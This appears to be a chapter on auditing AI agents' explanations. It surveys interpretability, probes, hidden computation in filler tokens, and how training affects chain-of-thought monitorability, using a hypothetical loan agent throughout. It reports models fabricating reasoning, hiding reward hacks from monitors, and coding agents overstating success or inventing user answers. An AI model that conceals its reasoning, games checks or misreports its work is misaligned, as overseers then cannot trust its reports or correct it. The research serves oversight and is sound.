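Editing and resampling treat the model as a closed box. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to open it with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps behind a single output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in 2024. The method has four stages:

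1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original but contains 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. One neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, while a feature often corresponds to a single recognizable concept, such as Texas.
2. For one prompt, calculate which features activated which others and which of them led to the output. Remove the minor connections.
3. Group related features and label the groups by hand.
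4. Test the resulting diagram by suppressing or activating the same features in the original model.

When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, which it never wrote down.

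The graphs also showed that some explanations didn't match the computation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel routes, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. That method also gives 95, so an auditor who redid the sum would find nothing wrong with the explanation.

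In another case, a user asked the model to check a calculation that included the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't work out. The user said they had got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to get 4. The graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, when the user didn't suggest an answer, the model described using a calculator although it had guessed.

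An auditor could expose the imaginary calculator by checking the execution log for a tool call, but could not detect the backward derivation from any log, because each written step follows from the one before. A colleague's note recommending refusal could likewise lead the loan agent to pick whichever credit report put the ratio above 43%.

Working backwards may be an ordinary ability. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the final word, "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. A commenter on Anthropic's post about the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, suggested that the contrived calculation was a special case of this planning.

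These cases show what can happen but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from those successes. The replacement model is also an imperfect copy that leaves part of the original's activity unexplained. An auditor couldn't yet rely on one of these graphs to explain a particular refusal.

### Whether models can report their own processing

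The addition example shows that a model can misdescribe its own processing, but it might still describe some of it correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report about itself as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, so the model can't just infer its state from what it has already written. The model must also represent the state to itself before putting it into words.

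A model's description of itself may be accurate without being grounded, for example if it calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to. An explanation requested in a new session can't meet the internality condition, because the model can then use only the transcript.

Lindsey tested models by injecting a known concept into their internal activity and asking whether they noticed anything. The models reported their states accurately only some of the time. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that disturbing a model's internal state changed its reports. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider Lindsey's conclusion too strong. They argue that the models may detect that something is unusual without monitoring their own internal states.

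Other research has compared what models can tell about themselves with what outsiders can tell about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour appeared to use information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. In another, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers often can't settle whether a model is introspecting. It proposes checking whether the model's decision and its report rely on the same internal computation, which requires access to the model's internals.

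This evidence doesn't justify treating an agent's account of its own processing as an observation. Even if self-prediction became reliable, a lender would have little use for it in the postcode case, because the lender can test that case directly.

### When the model has settled on an answer

Attribution graphs take too much work to use on reasoning that runs to hundreds of steps. A much simpler tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about a model, such as its eventual answer, from the model's internal activity.

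In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when forced to answer immediately. They also compared it with the output of an AI monitor that read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the model had settled on.

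On general exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the monitor could identify an answer. When DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the model's eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

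On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, all three predictions for DeepSeek-R1 began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning, so a score of zero means that they rose at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning was performative even on hard questions. These models are far larger than Jia and Mu's, and the method is different, but the evidence again suggests that reasoning is less performative on hard tasks.

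The researchers also examined moments when DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization. These moments made up 2.0% of steps in exam responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other exam responses. An expression of doubt is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but the abstract's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts overstates the result. The loan agent's remark about two people with the same name deserves similar, moderate weight as evidence that the agent was uncertain.

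An applicant's income and debts may be enough to predict a refusal before the agent has decided anything, so a probe can mislead unless it is compared with a simple classifier that sees only the input text. Mendi and Bent made this comparison using AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen "speak" case above a randomly chosen "silent" one (0.5 is chance). Before the reasoning, their probe scored 0.664 and the text classifier 0.631, so there was little sign that Qwen3-8B had already decided. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe still scored only about 0.64 to 0.68, but it reached 0.976 at the end. When they trained the same model to answer directly, a probe scored 0.997 before the model had written anything.

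Information that a probe can detect may also play no part in the decision. Jia and Mu trained a probe that predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether Gemma would follow an inserted error. But pushing the model's activity along a single direction taken from a probe did not change the outcome, and pushing along eight directions together changed only about a quarter of the cases in which Gemma followed the error. A probe could give an auditor reason to suspect that a refusal was settled early, but confirming what caused it would require an experiment on the inputs.

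### Computation that leaves no text

Even a full transcript omits any steps that the model carries out without writing them down. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that models producing only meaningless filler could match the performance of written reasoning on certain tasks. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler, and Lanham and colleagues had found the same with theirs. By late 2025 this had changed. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition maths problems from 45% to 51% when it answered without written reasoning.

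*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what happens during the filler. Two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, were given problems with definite intermediate values, such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on adding two facts.

The researchers could recover much of the model's hidden reasoning. As DeepSeek V3 processed a row of dots, its internal activity encoded the first fact, then the second, and finally their sum. When it answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing, so the failure was usually in the addition. Their decoding method, which used an AI judge but no labelled examples, recovered intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases.

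To check whether the model used this information, they copied the internal state stored at the dots from one problem into another. On questions that required recalling a fact and doing an addition, the model then gave the first problem's answer in 13% of cases, and that answer became much more likely overall. The dots were identical in both problems, so a reader comparing the transcripts would have seen no difference in the supposed reasoning.

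A row of dots would make an auditor suspicious, but ordinary text can also hide computation, as Claude's two-route addition and its unwritten step through Texas show. The loan agent could compare the two credit reports with the applicant's postcode while writing an unremarkable sentence about the debt ratio. The hidden calculations that researchers have decoded so far are short and divide cleanly into steps, and the same methods may work less well on a judgment about an applicant.

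An auditor who has the model's weights can reproduce its internal activity, apart from small numerical differences, by running the exact stored text back through the same version of the model. This requires no recording of the original activity and no new decision from the model. A lender that uses an open-weight agent can therefore keep this examination possible by saving the complete text and the exact model version. With a closed commercial model, only the provider can do this.

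## How training changes what the reasoning reveals

A lender that saves its agent's exact model version can study that version later, but the findings may not apply to the next version. Training rewards a model mainly for its answers and actions, but it also changes the model's reasoning text. Developers can make that text more or less informative, sometimes by accident.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning text

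Reward hacking means earning a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can reduce this penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

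Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training on what the reasoning reveals, using a small existing run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

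Anyone who tracked only hacking terms would have concluded that the model was hacking less. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If hacks increased in line with their associated features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). The share mentioned fell much less, in relative terms, than the use of hacking terms, so the model may also have described the hacks it did mention more briefly or in different words.

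In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the decline, but it is a single comparison, and a small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. Dragan and Popa cite the result to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The change matters to an auditor because reasoning that doesn't mention hacking becomes weaker evidence that a solution is honest. Suppose 10% of solutions are hacks and the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions hacking. At the start of the run, a solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking has a 1.2% chance of being a hack. At the end, the chance is 3.9%.

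A lender could repeat Google's accident by fine-tuning its agent with a grader that can see the reasoning text and penalizes any mention of postcodes. The agent may then learn to leave postcodes out of its reasoning while still using them.

### Concealment without a penalty

Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't always prevent the problem. Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In the coding task, a program only had to pass two tests that the model could see. In the maths task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The third task was to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial one. They made the models more likely to exploit the loopholes in the first two tasks by fine-tuning the coding model on examples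 of this and putting hints in the maths prompt.

When the models were rewarded only for the task, an AI monitor that read their reasoning became much less accurate on maths and Lean. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor lowered the monitor's accuracy on all three tasks.

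The reasoning stayed easy to read throughout, with average legibility above 3.9 out of 4. On maths, rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor raised coverage, or completeness, from 2.1 to 3.3 out of 4, so an auditor who took a fuller explanation as a sign of honesty would have trusted the wrong model.

Other changes to a model can make its reasoning less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning says. Some architectural changes let a model do more without written reasoning, as does lower perplexity, meaning the underlying model predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect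 but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had offered some reassurance in March, since a model with little control over its reasoning text should be less able to hide things there. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

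### Training a model to admit an influence

Researchers have also tried to make reasoning more informative. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that lets a reader predict what it would have done in a slightly different case. Their main version uses hints like those in the hint tests:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and run the model with and without it.
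2. Show a second model, the simulator, the cued question with the first model's reasoning and answer. Ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction.
4. Train the model towards the texts that led to correct predictions and away from those that didn't, then repeat for up to six rounds.

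A false admission misleads the simulator as much as an omission does, so the model can't succeed by always saying that a cue influenced it. On a set of logic questions, training raised the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator recognized from 12% to 87% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while false alarms stayed below 3%. On Hase and Potts's combined score for detection and false alarms, training beat the best prompt by 25 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and beat higher reasoning effort by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. Training usually lowered accuracy on the questions by one or two points.

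The training makes the model disclose an influence but doesn't make it resist that influence. In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat their husband's donut and added that they thought it wasn't. Before the training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and agreed, without attributing its answer to the user's opinion. After the training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would otherwise answer "Yes", then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. The decision was no better, but an auditor could now see from the reasoning that the user's opinion had changed the answer.

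### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues tried a reward that needs neither a list of hidden influences nor a monitor. The model generates 16 reasoning texts for the same prompt x, each followed by an output. The reward for reasoning text zᵢ and its output oᵢ is:

reward = log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [(1/16) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

The first term is high if the output is likely after its own reasoning, and the second is high if the output is also likely after the other texts. The reward is therefore largest when the reasoning distinguishes this output from the alternatives, for example when the model writes that it will hard-code two test answers and then does so. The researchers also divide by the output's length so that long outputs gain no advantage.

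They added this reward to those for completing the task and satisfying the monitor. The coding model gradually stopped hacking, the maths model never started, and the Lean model hacked less but did not stop. The monitor also stayed more accurate than it was without the new reward, though less consistently on Lean.

A model could game the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. An AI judge classed only about 1% of the responses as deliberate gaming.

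Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained on the same measure in a separate stage after ordinary training, with no reward for the task. They also concentrated training on the less informative texts in each group and added a penalty that limits how far the model may change the output that follows a given text. The penalty discourages the model from developing a private code in which familiar words lead to different actions.

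They tested the method on three models whose reasoning earlier training had deliberately made less informative:

| Earlier training | Model | Before the extra stage | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded shorter reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | Combined legibility and coverage had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | Recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the saving in length |
| Rewarded code that passed visible tests while evading a monitor | Qwen2.5-7B | Monitor caught 1.4% of hacks | 37.4% |
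| Used documents about concealing product defects and about a monitor that looks for concealment | GPT-OSS-120B | Monitor caught 39.5% of false denials of defects | 93.1% |

Longer reasoning alone does not explain the gain in the coding experiment. When a model was rewarded for writing about as much text, the detection rate was only 3.9%. Removing the limit on changes to the output raised detection to 54.5%, but it also raised false alarms from 3.9% to 20.1%. With the full method, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

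The method also helped with a model whose reasoning nobody had degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, AI monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a small DeepSeek model would respond safely. On one set, a monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

Monitoring results can improve because the model's behaviour has changed rather than because its reasoning has become more candid. The researchers distinguish revelation, in which the model does the same thing but discloses it, from replacement, in which it does something else. In the coding experiment, hacking fell from 86.3% of responses to 26.6%, and most of the improvement in correct solutions came from replacement. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar distinction between training a model's self-descriptions to match its behaviour and training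 its behaviour to match its self-descriptions. A lender might welcome either revelation or replacement, but only revelation helps an auditor find out why an agent refused an applicant.

Anwar and colleagues also found some evidence that the reasoning was more faithful after the extra training. In the coding and product-defect experiments, cutting the reasoning short changed the outcome more than before, and the outputs agreed better with the reasoning. On the harmful requests, the reasoning became more consistent with the responses, but its influence on them did not measurably increase.

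### Influences the training did not cover

Auditors often look for influences that nobody anticipated, so it matters whether a model trained to disclose some influences will also disclose others. Hase and Potts found that it sometimes does. They trained models on six kinds of cue and tested them on six others, and Qwen3-235B's combined score on the unfamiliar cues rose from 35% to 70%. When they trained a smaller OpenAI model on general-knowledge questions, its score on three other sets of questions also rose, by 28 to 47 points.

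The score rose only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer. All the questions had two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, but the model did not treat the two alike. This is worrying for lending, where a postcode may well act as a reason against approval.

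Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied changes to the questions, such as asking about a different substance or reversing "most" and "least". The simulator's predictions improved by only about two points, and training on either kind of change did not help with the other.

The mutual-information reward doesn't depend on a list of influences, but it does little to train a model to disclose a bias that it applies consistently. Suppose the postcode makes the loan agent refuse an applicant in all 16 attempts, and every reasoning text cites the debt ratio. Each text then predicts the refusal equally well. The two terms in the formula cancel, so the reward for the decision is zero, and mentioning the postcode wouldn't raise it.

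None of these experiments involved loan decisions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues also leave open whether the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion. Extending their method to agents that take many steps would take a lot of computation, because the developer would have to generate and score many alternative continuations.

### What to ask about a model's training

In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the usefulness of reasoning text. An auditor who plans to rely on an agent's rationales can ask the developer, and any company that has fine-tuned the model since, about those decisions:

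- Did any reward or penalty depend on the reasoning text, even by accident? The developer should be able to explain what each grader could see. A policy against training on reasoning text isn't enough, since Google's penalty reached it unintentionally.
- Did training reward shorter reasoning? If so, a missing step may reflect cost-cutting, and its absence says less about what the model considered.
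- Did anyone train the model to disclose influences, and which ones? The developer should have results for kinds of influence that were not used in training, including some that count against an option.
- How well does the model perform without written reasoning, and how well can it control its reasoning when told to? draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks all leading developers to publish how the first of these abilities changes as their base models improve, as OpenAI has done.
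- Which model version produced the rationale, and did the developer test that version? An admission rate measured on an earlier version may be out of date.

A lender that fine-tunes the agent can answer some of these questions itself by running the same hint test on sample applications before and after. If the agent's rationales acknowledge the hint less often after fine-tuning, but the hint still affects at least as many decisions, the fine-tuning has made the rationales less reliable.

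## Agents' reports compared with their logs in real use

A lender that has measured how often its agent's rationales acknowledge a hint still has to check whether the agent did what it reported doing. Report accuracy is easier to check than the cause of a decision. The lender has to run experiments to find out whether a postcode caused a refusal, but it can see whether the agent requested a credit report by looking in the execution log, which the agent doesn't write. A report can describe tests that the model never ran, but the log shows a test run only if the model requested one.

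### The SWE-chat corpus

Much of the evidence on how accurate agents' reports are in ordinary use comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The developers installed a tool from Entire.io that saves each session alongside the resulting code, and chose to publish these records on GitHub. Each session includes the developer's prompts, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The first release, in April 2026, contained nearly 6,000 sessions from 205 projects. By September, the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects.

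The tasks and users are real, but the sample is unusual. It covers early adopters working on public code. About 69% of the September sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code, and about 16% came from Entire.io's own project. A session never enters the corpus if the developer abandons everything the agent produced, so the worst failures are probably underrepresented. Coding also leaves unusually good evidence, such as test results and version histories. Reports from agents that process loans or deal with customers may be harder to check, and the corpus doesn't show whether they are more or less accurate.

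The corpus is useful partly because developers often test what the agent tells them. According to Baumann and colleagues, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns.

### How much of the log a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed the 5,851 sessions in the first release. They treated the agent's final message in each session as its work report and had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split it into separate claims. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using fixed rules where possible and the model's judgment elsewhere. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matched:

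omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions in the log)

Suppose an agent reads three files, edits one, reads another and makes a second edit. It then reports, "I updated the handler and ran the tests." The first claim matches one of the edits, but the agent ran no tests. The report covers one of the six actions, so omission is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

Across 5,115 sessions, reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions, mentioning about one in eleven. The researchers also gave the model each report on its own and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored each list against the log using F1, which combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of logged actions that are listed. The average F1 was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

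Both figures largely reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a claim to have read all the configuration files counts as one action even if there were twenty files. A four-claim report on 59 actions therefore can't have an omission score below 0.93, however good a summary it is. If all four claims are correct, its F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, which is close to the median of 0.14.

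Many of these omissions are harmless, because a developer rarely needs to know about every file the agent opened. But a lender needs to know that its agent found two credit reports and picked one, and the omission score gives that choice no more weight than any other action. About 1,150 of the 355,942 logged actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder. An auditor would learn more from the omission rate for those commands than from the average for all actions.

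A thin report is also a poor warning sign. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. (The abstract describes omission as unrelated to whether a session needed human correction, which slightly overstates the result.)

### Whether reports drift towards the plan

An agent that departs from its plan may still describe the plan when it reports what it did. To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They compared the sequences using the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, even if other steps come between them.

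divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report

Suppose the agent in the earlier example had planned to read the configuration, edit the handler and run the tests.

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, read, write, read, write |
| Report | write, execute |

The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is (2 − 1) / 2, or 0.5. A positive repair score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

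In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero, and 38.7% of scores were positive. Repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude that reports follow the log when the agent sticks to its plan, but shift back towards the plan when the agent departs from it.

The formulas produce part of this pattern. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so every sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. Repair can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from the plan. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the sequences, but that doesn't remove this effect. Swapping reports between sessions and recalculating the correlation would show how much of it comes from the formulas.

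The drift is still plausible, since the agent has its plan in its context when it writes the report. An auditor shouldn't treat agreement between the plan and the report as corroboration, because the same model wrote both.

### A model that was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used an automated process to estimate how many claims were unsupported. The result was 35.3%, but they draw no conclusion from it because the model used in the process failed a check against human judgment. For 99 claims that the fixed rules couldn't settle, they judged by hand whether the log supported each one. The model's verdict matched the human one only 56% of the time. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% for the human coder. An auditor who gave a model the same job without checking its verdicts could approve many unsupported claims.

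In one hand-checked case, an agent reported that all tests passed, but its commands had only searched the text of the test files. In another, an agent reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but its log contained commands that inspected an earlier automated test run and none that created a pull request.

### How often reports contain false or unsupported claims

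In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had people check agents' reports against their logs. They randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that clearly described the agent's work. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as "unfaithful", their term for inaccurate reporting, if it contradicted the records or went beyond what the records established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

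Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one such claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The true share could be higher, because some claims couldn't be resolved with the available evidence. However, the 162 include any long and otherwise accurate report that contained a single exaggeration.

Yang and colleagues classified the errors using a different set of 339 claims, which agents had corrected or admitted were wrong after users challenged them.

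| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording, but no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

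The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. They cover only the errors that users noticed. Overstated success may be the easiest kind to notice, because the user tries the feature and it fails. A result credited to the wrong version of a program could go unnoticed for much longer, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all errors.

Agents that made false claims had often done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result, but to a place from which it couldn't reach the requested pull request. An auditor who found the tests in the log might wrongly accept the whole report. The auditor has to check each claim separately against what the logged results show.

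### Two cases from 2026

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) describes a session in which an agent was supposed to interview a user about product decisions and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and it returned an acknowledgment but no answer for all sixteen questions. After each one, the agent's reasoning text attributed a specific choice to the user, such as merging automatically when possible. The agent saved the file and presented a summary of about a dozen decisions. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted it had made them up.

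The reasoning text would have misled an auditor here, because it contained the same invented choices as the report. Only the tool results in the log exposed the problem before the user objected.

In the second case, from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live version of the software was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but the result was for an older version. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started. An auditor would have had to compare the version numbers to catch the error. It resembles the error in the hypothetical loan case, where the agent relied on a genuine credit report about the wrong person.

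### Why the published rates differ

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of developer sessions, examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions, so the study partly overlaps with the two above. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, then label each problem. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample of episodes as genuine, and GPT-5.4's labels for the type of problem matched expert labels 84% of the time.

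Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to look for "overselling", meaning messages that would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

| Study | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% |
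| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of developer pushback that involved an inaccurate report | 22.58% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The second figure excludes every false claim that the developer missed or worked around without comment, and it can't be converted into a share of reports. The third excludes ordinary exaggeration. The first is the starting point for an auditor deciding whether to accept reports without checking them, while the third is more useful for estimating how often serious incidents occur.

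All three rates mainly measure false statements. Transluce found misleading omissions harder to detect, because a judge has to check the entire transcript to establish that the agent skipped a required step and didn't mention it.

The rates may also depend heavily on the task. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher complains that agents often oversell their work. He notes that his use probably makes such problems more common and more visible, because he often gives agents very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

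It's unclear whether reports are becoming less accurate. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes per user turn fell, so inaccurate reports may not have become more frequent. The increase in share was not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools when the researchers analysed them separately. Some of it may therefore reflect the growing use of command-line agents, where inaccurate reports made up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in editors.

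### Correcting a report after a challenge

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the original report until the agent or user had finished dealing with the problem. This took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average. The recorded time excludes pauses while the user read and typed, so the time developers spent is unknown.

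Some of that activity went into completing the work. In the "Done" case, the agent had to find the contributor's repository, push the changes there and confirm that the pull request had received them. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Frustration with software that still didn't work may explain part of the difference.

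Agents seldom start such corrections themselves. Across all types of problem in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of cases with a visible resolution. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent would have corrected a false claim that nobody challenged.

### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record of the work up to that point, and then takes three steps:

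1. It identifies the claims in the report that it can check.
2. It compares each claim with the record, looking for the kinds of error that the researchers had found in the admitted cases.
3. It gives a verdict on each claim, with the evidence and a reason.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same report and record and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

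| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false or unsupported claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Share of unflagged claims that were false or unsupported | 3.3% | 9.8% |

These scores imply that about a fifth of the claims were false or unsupported. If the detector doesn't flag a claim, the chance that the claim is bad falls from about 20% to 3.3%. That is strong evidence about one claim but weaker evidence about a whole report, because reports averaged about six claims each. If errors were independent, a report with six unflagged claims would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one bad claim. The actual chance is probably lower, because bad claims tend to occur together.

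Both methods had access to the full record, so the difference between them comes from how the researchers directed the model. It doesn't measure how much the record adds to the report, which the next section covers.

The detector may also look better than it is, because the researchers who built it also annotated the claims, and they acknowledge that the detector and the annotations could share errors. The detector was sometimes too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that installing a package had created a particular file, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. An auditor using a similar tool should have people check a sample of the claims it flags and a sample of those it accepts.

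### An AI companion checked against its source code

There is little comparable evidence outside coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a second corpus on which to repeat their study, but one candidate recorded only the agent's actions and screen coordinates, and no text written by the agent to compare with them.

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a Japanese-language AI companion they had built. Nine of their colleagues used it for about a month. They compared Lita's descriptions of itself with the users' opinions, the logs of what it wrote to memory, and its source code. They classed each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, much like the three verdicts Zhao proposes for claims about agents.

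Lita stored facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing. A new observation or first-person entry that resembled an old one was supposed to strengthen it, but this never happened for any of the 402 observations or 184 entries about Lita itself. The code checked for similarity by splitting each entry at its spaces and looking for at least three words in common. Japanese text doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the code treated each entry as a single word and never found a match.

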